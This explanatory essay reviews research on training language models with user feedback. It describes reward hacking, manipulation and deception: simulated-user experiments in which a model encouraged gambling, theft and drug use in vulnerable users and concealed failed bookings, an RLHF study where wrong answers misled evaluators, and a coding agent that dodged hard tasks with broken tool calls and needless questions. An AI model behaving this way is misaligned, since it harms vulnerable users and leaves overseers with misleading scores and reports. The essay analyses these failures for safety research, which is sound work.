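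Micah Carroll, who co-led the simulated-user experiment, says in his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that a system trained on human feedback has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary."

### The experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta had already safety-trained the model, and in most of the experiment's settings it almost always behaved well at first.

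In each round of training, the model answered messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in the voice of users. Another language model then took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and updated the model with KTO. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

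| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
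| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls her plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices.

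Action advice is the clearest case of a model influencing the user who rates it. A separate language model estimated how likely the user was to take the action after reading the reply. Users who took it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could raise its reward by changing what the user did.

The therapy result is less surprising than it sounds, because in the overspending scenario the researchers told the simulated rater that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and hates replies that refuse to engage. A model trained on such ratings will learn to affirm. The result is worrying only if a few users like this can affect a model that mostly talks to other people.

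### Harming 2 percent of users

Williams and colleagues mixed exploitable users with others who gave sensible ratings. The model received notes about each user, as an assistant with a memory feature might. The notes described exploitable users as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

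One comparison shows how much the notes affected a model trained with 10 percent exploitable users. A restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model tells him to take it. When they describe him as willing to examine his addiction, it suggests exercise or meditation instead. His message and the rest of his history are identical in both cases.

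The model could also target exploitable users using a cue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behavior even faster. When both groups sent identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

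However, these variations used an even mix of the two groups, which makes targeting much easier. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 4 points with an exploitable user and loses 4 points with anyone else. It then gains points on average only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. In an even mix, even a weak cue is enough. If only 2 percent of users are exploitable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the others.

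The notes in the 2 percent experiment were designed to separate the groups, and few real conversations contain such a strong cue. A company that stores months of chats with each user might have cues closer to that strength.

### Why averages hide the harm

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are exploitable, and training leaves the model's behavior toward the other 980 unchanged.

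| | 980 other users | 20 exploitable users | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers after training | 0% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Average rating before training | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.92 |
| Average rating after training | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.02 |

The average rating has gone up slightly, which looks like an improvement. The overall rate of harmful answers is only 1.8 percent, so the company could easily mistake them for scattered errors. If a reviewer reads one answer from each of 50 randomly chosen users, there is about a 40 percent chance that none is harmful.

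Breaking the results down by group would reveal the problem only if the company knew which groups to compare and measured harm directly. If it compared ratings instead, the exploitable users would appear to be the most satisfied.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the training data. One likely reason is that such examples rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behavior, so a model can learn to handle them well and still encourage the exploitable users.

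The second remedy was to filter conversations before training. GPT-4o-mini read each one and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers also tried giving it a set of written principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case.

In booking help, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The anniversary example shows why this can happen. If a filter removes the false claim, which was rated 9, the suggestion to eat at home, rated 6, becomes the highest-rated option left, above admitting the failure. The simulated error message also included an instruction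 not to suggest booking after an error, which may have made steering easier to learn.

The filter missed the steering even though its input included the failed booking attempt and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see it. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that got through. A stricter filter might have done better. Newer methods include rewards aimed specifically at deception and signals from a model's monitoring of itself, according to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026).

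### Benchmarks that barely moved

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy benchmark tests whether a user's guess changes the model's answer to a quiz question. The second tests whether the model praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained only on exploitable users. The therapy model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored about the same as the original model.

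The model trained on action advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, so the harmful behavior wasn't confined to the training scenarios. These benchmarks had little chance of catching it because their quiz questions don't resemble a dependent user asking for permission to gamble. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's benchmark scores, but the model still treated exploitable users about as badly as before. A company that relied on the scores would have concluded that the added data had worked. More specific tests are beginning to appear. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), for example, is about measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

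The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against it in one of 20 attempts. A reviewer can therefore find warning signs in written reasoning, but writing it out did almost nothing to prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning may also not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

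### The experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make wrong answers more convincing to real people. The researchers used two tasks for which they could check the correct answer independently.

In the first task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on users' choices on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena). In the second task, a model wrote short programs. There was too little human feedback for a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly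 relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge the answers about stories, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the story as they did so. Those judging code had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

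| | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose although the models' correctness barely improved. When evaluators judged the model trained with the specific reward model, they did worse than chance. The trained model sometimes backed a wrong answer with invented statistics or a fake quotation, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The code became harder to read, and faulty programs often passed all the tests evaluators wrote.

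Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the story model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after training, but with so few people the difference is only just statistically significant. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

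### A failed replication

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to build on this work, but they became suspicious when the trained story model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). They then found that the training code cut every story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. The reward models received none of the story text. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

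The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one. Making the argument more persuasive was almost the only way to increase the reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer Llama model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but this last run suggests that the older model or the prompts also contributed.

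They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though this is much less severe. Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This is a fair point about the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should get only a fragment of the story.

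The original human judgments still show that a model trained to sound right can fool people who have the source text but little time to read it. They are weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. However, the reward model's failure to check facts is quite realistic for satisfaction signals, since a classifier that predicts hearts doesn't check them either. The replication suggests that the risk is greatest where correct answers don't easily raise the model's reward.

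*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives another example of a model becoming less honest as satisfaction with its responses rises. After RLHF, an evaluator gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent of the model's responses, a 48 percent increase. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured became much more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, about 4 to 10 percent.

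### How far the results apply to real assistants

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment by Williams and colleagues with real users. Their experiment used small models, and its simulated users depended on prompts the researchers wrote. Simulated users can exaggerate how many people reward harmful advice, even when they are realistic in other ways. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) are optimistic about simulated users, citing studies in which language models imitate aspects of human thinking.

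Some details are also unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues admit. The booking tool always failed, and in action advice the harmful choice always turned out well at first. They reply that they meant to show such behavior can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for it to emerge. That argument is stronger for therapy talk than for action advice, because they tested it only on therapy talk.

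The researchers found similar behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, still small by 2026 standards. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm than with one or two turns. More capable models may be better at recognizing vulnerable users, but they may also have more robust safety training, and the experiment can't show which matters more.

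Newer simulations avoid some of these problems. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3 8B model plays learners who give only praise or harmless style preferences and who accept refusals. The researchers repeatedly update a model on this feedback. If that model gets worse, the cause can't be a rater who wanted harmful encouragement. The paper claims more generally that misalignment can build up over repeated rounds of apparently harmless training.

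Williams and colleagues also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. A critique that Carroll himself helped write has since weakened that support. Later papers, including *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, still cite the two studies together. Even without the flaws in the training setup, the comparison would be imperfect, because users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general.

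The best evidence from real users is indirect. Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, so at least some real feedback rewards the kind of answers the simulated users rewarded. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback. One of these platforms was an app from Chai, the company that tested engagement rewards on its users. But such apps may also attract more vulnerable people, and nobody has shown that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

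## Training a coding agent on live user behavior

A reward can go wrong even when users don't favor flattery. Cursor, the code editor company, trains its coding models on programmers' reactions. Because of a rule about which records Cursor kept, one of those models learned to break off tasks it was likely to fail. The evidence comes mainly from Cursor's own blog posts, which give few details.

### Tab, the autocomplete model

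Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has no shortage of signals. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

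0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25 percent. Below that, the model does better by staying silent, as Cursor intended.

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate came from leaving out bad ones. If the old rate was 30 percent, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have shown. This helps anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting, but the higher rate doesn't mean that Tab wrote more useful code.

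A developer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which the editor logs a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion is therefore logged as rejecting it. Training on such a log would favor short suggestions whether or not programmers prefer them.

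### A new version every five hours

Composer does more than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding sessions, but these must also simulate the programmer, who is much harder to imitate than the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can also sometimes recognize a simulated session and behave differently in it.

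In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions:

1. Cursor serves the current version to programmers and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Its software turns their reactions, such as kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
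5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a version and collect the next batch of data.

The speed matters because of how the update works. For Tab, Cursor used a policy gradient method, which changes the weights in the direction

average of [reward × ∇ log P(response | request)]

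The second factor is the change in the weights that would make a response more likely. The formula is correct only if the average is taken over responses from the model that Cursor is about to update. After the update, the responses in the existing log come from an older model.

Suppose programmers complain that Composer's explanations are too long. Training shortens the explanations, which helps at first. After several updates they may be too short to follow, but the old log contains no explanations that short and so no complaints about them. More training on that log would keep shortening the explanations. A fresh log would include the new complaints. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for using fresh data: training on older data is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. They add that even fresh data is noisy, and that they need large batches to see progress.

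### Broken tool calls

Even fresh data can mislead training if the company discards part of it. To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, an instruction that the editor's software carries out. Some calls are invalid, such as those naming a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example brought no negative reward.

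Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of success. An honest attempt earns on average

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A discarded example adds nothing to the update, like a reward of 0, which is better than −0.4. An honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so a broken call does better whenever p is below 50 percent. The same arithmetic applies to Tab, but Cursor gave Tab the option of doing nothing deliberately and gave it to Composer by accident.

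Cursor did not have to reward broken calls for them to become more common. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses became more likely. These included broken calls, which training could never make less likely.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the worked example, a broken call now gets a reward of −1, which is 0.6 lower than the expected reward for an honest attempt. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a broken call whenever it has any chance of success.

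The filter could also have hidden the damage. In another invented example, programmers give Composer 60 easy tasks, on which it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 40 hard ones, on which it succeeds 30 percent of the time. If it tries them all, it completes 66, of which 54 are easy and 12 are hard. If it breaks off every hard task, it completes only the 54 easy ones, but the filter removes the hard tasks from the log, so the recorded success rate rises from 66 percent to 90 percent (54 of 60).

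### Questions instead of edits

In the second, less obvious exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, and it could avoid that by not editing. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the behavior through monitoring and modified the reward function, but they don't explain what they changed.

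This is harder to fix than broken calls because some questions are useful. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and asking first raises the chance of a successful edit from 30 to 80 percent. If Cursor scored the question by the result of the later edit, with +1 for success and −1 for failure, asking would average +0.6 and guessing −0.4. If the request was clear but the task was hard, asking would leave the chance at 30 percent and the average score at −0.4. This rule would reward useful questions, but Cursor would have to decide how to handle questions that programmers never answer. Discarding those cases would create a new gap in the data.

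At Meta, training on heart reactions cut follow-up questions by about half, while Cursor's reward led to too many. In both cases, the number of questions asked did not depend on how many questions users wanted.

Regression tests can miss a change like this if it is gradual, just as A/B tests could miss GPT-4o's drift toward flattery. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 a week. If each one made edits 1 percent less often than the one before, the total drop after a week would be 29 percent.

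The choice of tests matters too. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes a test of whether the model leaves the code alone when a programmer has only asked a question. A model that never edited anything would pass. CursorBench, the company's main benchmark, should be better at detecting such a model, because its tasks come from real coding sessions and typically require changes to many lines of code.

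### What the A/B test measured

Cursor ran an A/B test to measure the effect of live training on Composer 1.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), this version had already gone through 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer. With live training, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 percent.

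Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or sample sizes. If 10 percent of follow-ups normally express dissatisfaction and the 3.13 percent is a relative change, Cursor would need roughly 70,000 follow-ups per version to distinguish the drop from chance. Cursor probably has enough traffic, although many messages from the same programmer provide less evidence than the same number from different people.

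The first two measures are so close to the signals used in training that a larger sample wouldn't settle what the improvement means. The thumbs ratings in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o were similarly close to its training signals. Cursor was already using similar measures to judge its product in November 2025.

The persistence figure can even rise because the model avoids difficult edits. Suppose programmers request 70 safe edits, of which 90 percent persist, and 30 risky ones, of which half persist. In total, 78 of the 100 edits persist. If the model asks a question instead of making six of the risky edits, 75 of the remaining 94 persist, or 79.8 percent. That is a relative gain of 2.3 percent, about the same as Cursor's, but programmers end up with three fewer lasting edits unless the questions lead to edits that persist.

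Nothing in the post suggests that this explains Cursor's result, but the post doesn't report how often each version made edits, which would help rule it out. The drop in dissatisfaction may also be partly due to the shorter waits, since even a one-second delay shortened conversations in Chai's tests.

### How Tencent and Alibaba use programmers' feedback

Other companies have run into similar problems with stored logs. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model for Tencent's programming assistant CodeBuddy to suggest from the start the code that programmers eventually left in place. Sometimes the right suggestion was nothing, so the training data included empty examples, but too many of them made the model what they called "lazy." With 50,000 training examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best.

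Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Dong and colleagues call their production measures "un-gamifiable," which is too strong for the acceptance rate, because a model can raise it by making only the safest suggestions. Their other main measure, the share of code that came from the model, rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent, so the model had not simply started suggesting less. Dong and colleagues also worry that the code programmers keep may be a quick workaround, which would teach the model to write workarounds.

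In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labeled 76.6 percent of the engineers' follow-ups neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. It also judged whether each complaint was fair, since an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions.

The Qwen Team first trained a model to imitate the assistant's logged responses. Leaving out responses that had drawn complaints lowered the model's average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, apparently because even rejected responses contain useful code. A version of KTO that treated the rejected responses as negative examples worked better, scoring 59.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, one of the three benchmarks, against 54.2 percent for plain imitation. These benchmarks run tests on the code,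 so the gain doesn't depend on the feedback used in training, whereas Cursor's A/B results largely do.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, but real programmers have work to finish and are less forgiving, so their response to each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

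This is convincing for failures that programmers notice. If Composer breaks off a task or asks a third pointless question, the programmer can object. But Cursor has to receive the objection in a form it can use. When Cursor discarded sessions with broken calls, it also kept any signs of annoyance in them out of the training data. And it found the excess of questions by monitoring Composer's behavior, which it could also have done in a simulation.

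The argument is much weaker for failures that programmers overlook, like the deleted test in the third section, because the log records them as successes. Most feedback on Composer arrives within an hour of an edit, so a bug that appears three weeks later would probably come too late to affect the reward.

Simulations can also expose more cheating than Jackson and colleagues suggest. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a later model got around some simulated tasks. When Cursor deleted a feature and asked the model to rebuild it, the model once recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such tricks with automated monitoring tools. The Qwen Team combined monitoring with better task screening, and the share of test tasks that its model solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent.

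Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition." That is correct, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want. With both exploits it did not, because the model earned more reward by becoming less useful, and a rising score can't show whether the repaired reward does.

Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user checks on them. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. It will also be harder to trace to the step that went wrong, because one bad call barely changes the final reward in a session with hundreds of tool calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to respond the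 same way without the hint. This method works only for mistakes that Cursor has found.

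## Whether a classifier still measures satisfaction after a model is optimized against it

A company that has used a satisfaction classifier to train a model will usually want to keep using the classifier, for instance to compare the new model with its successor. Whether the classifier is still useful depends on what the company wants to know. A classifier has predictive validity if it predicts the logged reaction that its developers trained it on, such as a heart or a word of thanks, and construct validity if its score reflects what people take it to measure, such as satisfaction or benefit. Optimization can damage both, but a loss of predictive validity is much easier to notice.

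### Accurate forecasts of a worse signal

Suppose a classifier predicts that users will thank an assistant for 20 of every 100 answers. They do, and 18 of those 20 answers are correct. The company then trains a new model on the classifier's score. The classifier predicts 30 thanks per 100 answers for this model and is exactly right again, but only 18 of those 30 answers are correct. The classifier's predictive validity is still perfect, but its construct validity has declined because users now give thanks for 12 wrong answers instead of 2.

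The forecast can also be wrong. Perhaps the new model opens every answer with a compliment, which the old model rarely did. The classifier predicts 30 thanks, but users find the compliments tiresome and give only 15. The company can see this shortfall in its logs within days, but not the extra wrong answers, because the logs don't show which answers were correct.

Retraining the classifier on the new logs will usually make its predictions accurate again. It won't fix the wrong answers, because the labels still record whether users said thanks.

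### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a satisfaction signal |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking a high score also picks a lucky error in the score | Of four equally useful answers, the company shows the one whose wording the classifier happens to overrate |
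| Extremal | Optimization leads to cases unlike those in which the score tracked the goal | In old logs, satisfied users had often received one kind sentence, so the classifier gives an even higher score to an answer with ten |
| Causal | Acting on the score, or on something linked to it, breaks its link to the goal | The assistant ends each answer with "Say thanks if this helped!" and gets more thanks for the same help |
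| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A product team whose bonus depends on the thumbs-up rate asks for ratings only after easy tasks |

The regressional variant affects every imperfect measure. The extremal variant has two forms. The classifier may have learned too simple a rule, such as "kinder is better," which was accurate enough for the old model's answers. Or users may respond differently to answers outside the old model's range, for example by being annoyed at the tenth compliment although they liked the first. Even a classifier that fitted the old logs perfectly would then misjudge the new answers.

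Meta's goodbyes are an example of the causal variant, since adding a farewell doesn't make a conversation good.

Manheim and Garrabrant connect the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law with a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A policy can likewise exploit the measure it is rewarded on. Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, though they thought their own 2022 models were too weak to do this. The simulated booking assistant that hid its failures came closer, whether or not one describes it as having a goal.

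For satisfaction classifiers, each variant can occur in two places, because the classifier's score is a proxy for the user's reaction, and the reaction is a proxy for benefit to the user. If the classifier has learned that requests for thanks tend to elicit thanks, the request for thanks may leave the score an accurate measure of the reaction while making the reaction a worse measure of benefit.

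### Choosing the best of several responses

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

score = benefit + error

where benefit and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of four random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it. Choosing the best of four responses therefore raises the score by 1.46, and choosing the best of 100 raises it by 3.55.

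To find the gain in benefit, one needs the share of the score's variance that comes from benefit:

share = variance of benefit ÷ (variance of benefit + variance of error) = 1/2

The best of four responses is therefore 0.73 better than average, and the best of 100 is 1.77 better. Choosing from more responses still helps users, but the score rises twice as much as the benefit does. If the error had four times the variance of the benefit, the benefit would rise only a fifth as much as the score.

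Selection also lowers the correlation between score and benefit, so a low correlation after optimization doesn't prove that the classifier has broken down. The correlation is 0.71 across all responses, 0.57 among responses that each scored highest of four, and 0.39 among those that scored highest of 100. The selected responses all have high scores, so their scores vary less, while the benefit at any given score varies as much as before. A response that scores one point higher is still half a point better on average.

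### When a few high scores come from harmful responses

This example is optimistic because it assumes that the error is unrelated to benefit. Now suppose that one response in 1,000 tells a user who believes his neighbors are spying on him that he is right. He loves it, and it scores 8 but has a benefit of −3. All other responses are as before.

| | Best of 4 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
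| Score, independent errors only | 1.46 | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| Benefit, independent errors only | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Score, with rare harmful responses | 1.48 | 3.97 | 6.74 |
| Benefit, with rare harmful responses | 0.71 | 1.32 | −1.05 |

The harmful kind of response is almost never among four candidates, but it appears among 1,000 candidates 63 percent of the time, and when it does, it is almost always chosen. The score keeps rising, while users end up worse off than if the company had picked a response at random.

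A validation study on ordinary traffic would barely reveal the problem, because the correlation between score and benefit across all responses would be 0.68 instead of 0.71. Correlations mostly reflect typical responses, but strong optimization depends on the few that score highest.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Harmful responses aren't necessary for optimization to fail. It is enough that very large errors are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when the error X has a heavy tail, which means that for every positive t,

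e^(tx) × P(X > x)

grows without limit as x increases. The chance of an extreme error then shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The bell curve has a light tail, because its extremes become rare much faster than that.

If the score's errors are independent and light-tailed, and benefit has no upper limit, a policy that maximizes the score under a KL penalty provides more and more benefit as the developer relaxes the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more benefit than it provides.

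Suppose the original model produces a worthless response with a score of 10,000 once in a million attempts, and a new policy produces it once in 1,000 attempts but otherwise behaves the same. The new policy's average score is about 10 higher, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, a hundredth of the divergence from choosing the best of four responses. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, responses scoring above 10,000 would be so rare that producing one every 1,000 attempts would require a divergence of about 50,000, which the KL penalty would easily prevent.

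*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case is an example of the weak form, and the case of the suspicious neighbor is an example of the strong form.

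Kwa and colleagues also examined two language reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model's ordinary output. But it was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails depends on errors being independent of benefit, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice.

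If a satisfaction classifier outputs a probability, its score can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because no score exceeds 1. Using the log odds as the reward removes this limit. Even with the limit, a score can be far above average when the reaction is rare. If the classifier gives the average response a 0.1 percent chance of a heart, and the policy learns to write one response in 100 that the classifier rates at 50 percent, the average score rises about sixfold, even if the other 99 responses don't improve.

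### How quality rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this effect come from simulations by Gao and colleagues. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers replaced the human with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" score, as true quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's responses against one of the small models and tracked the gold score.

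They describe the result in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling,

gold score = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0. The constant α captures the initial improvement and β the later damage, and both can differ between the two methods. (The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

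Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the responses are no better than at the start. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gold score there is 1.25, and choosing the best of 60,000 lowers it to 1.16. The extra search makes the responses slightly worse, even though the small model gives them higher scores.

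Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000. It still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, so it does more than fit the results they used to choose it.

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize, and more training data generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

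The regressional variant can't explain the peak, because with independent, bell-shaped errors the gold score would keep rising with the small model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant. The policy moves toward responses unlike those in the small model's training data, where the small model's scores are less accurate.

These curves show a loss of predictive validity. The small model's scores stop predicting the large model's preferences, which the experiment treats as correct. Human raters who prefer flattery or miss an error are a further source of overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues note their experiment leaves out. The benefit to real users could therefore peak before their approval does.

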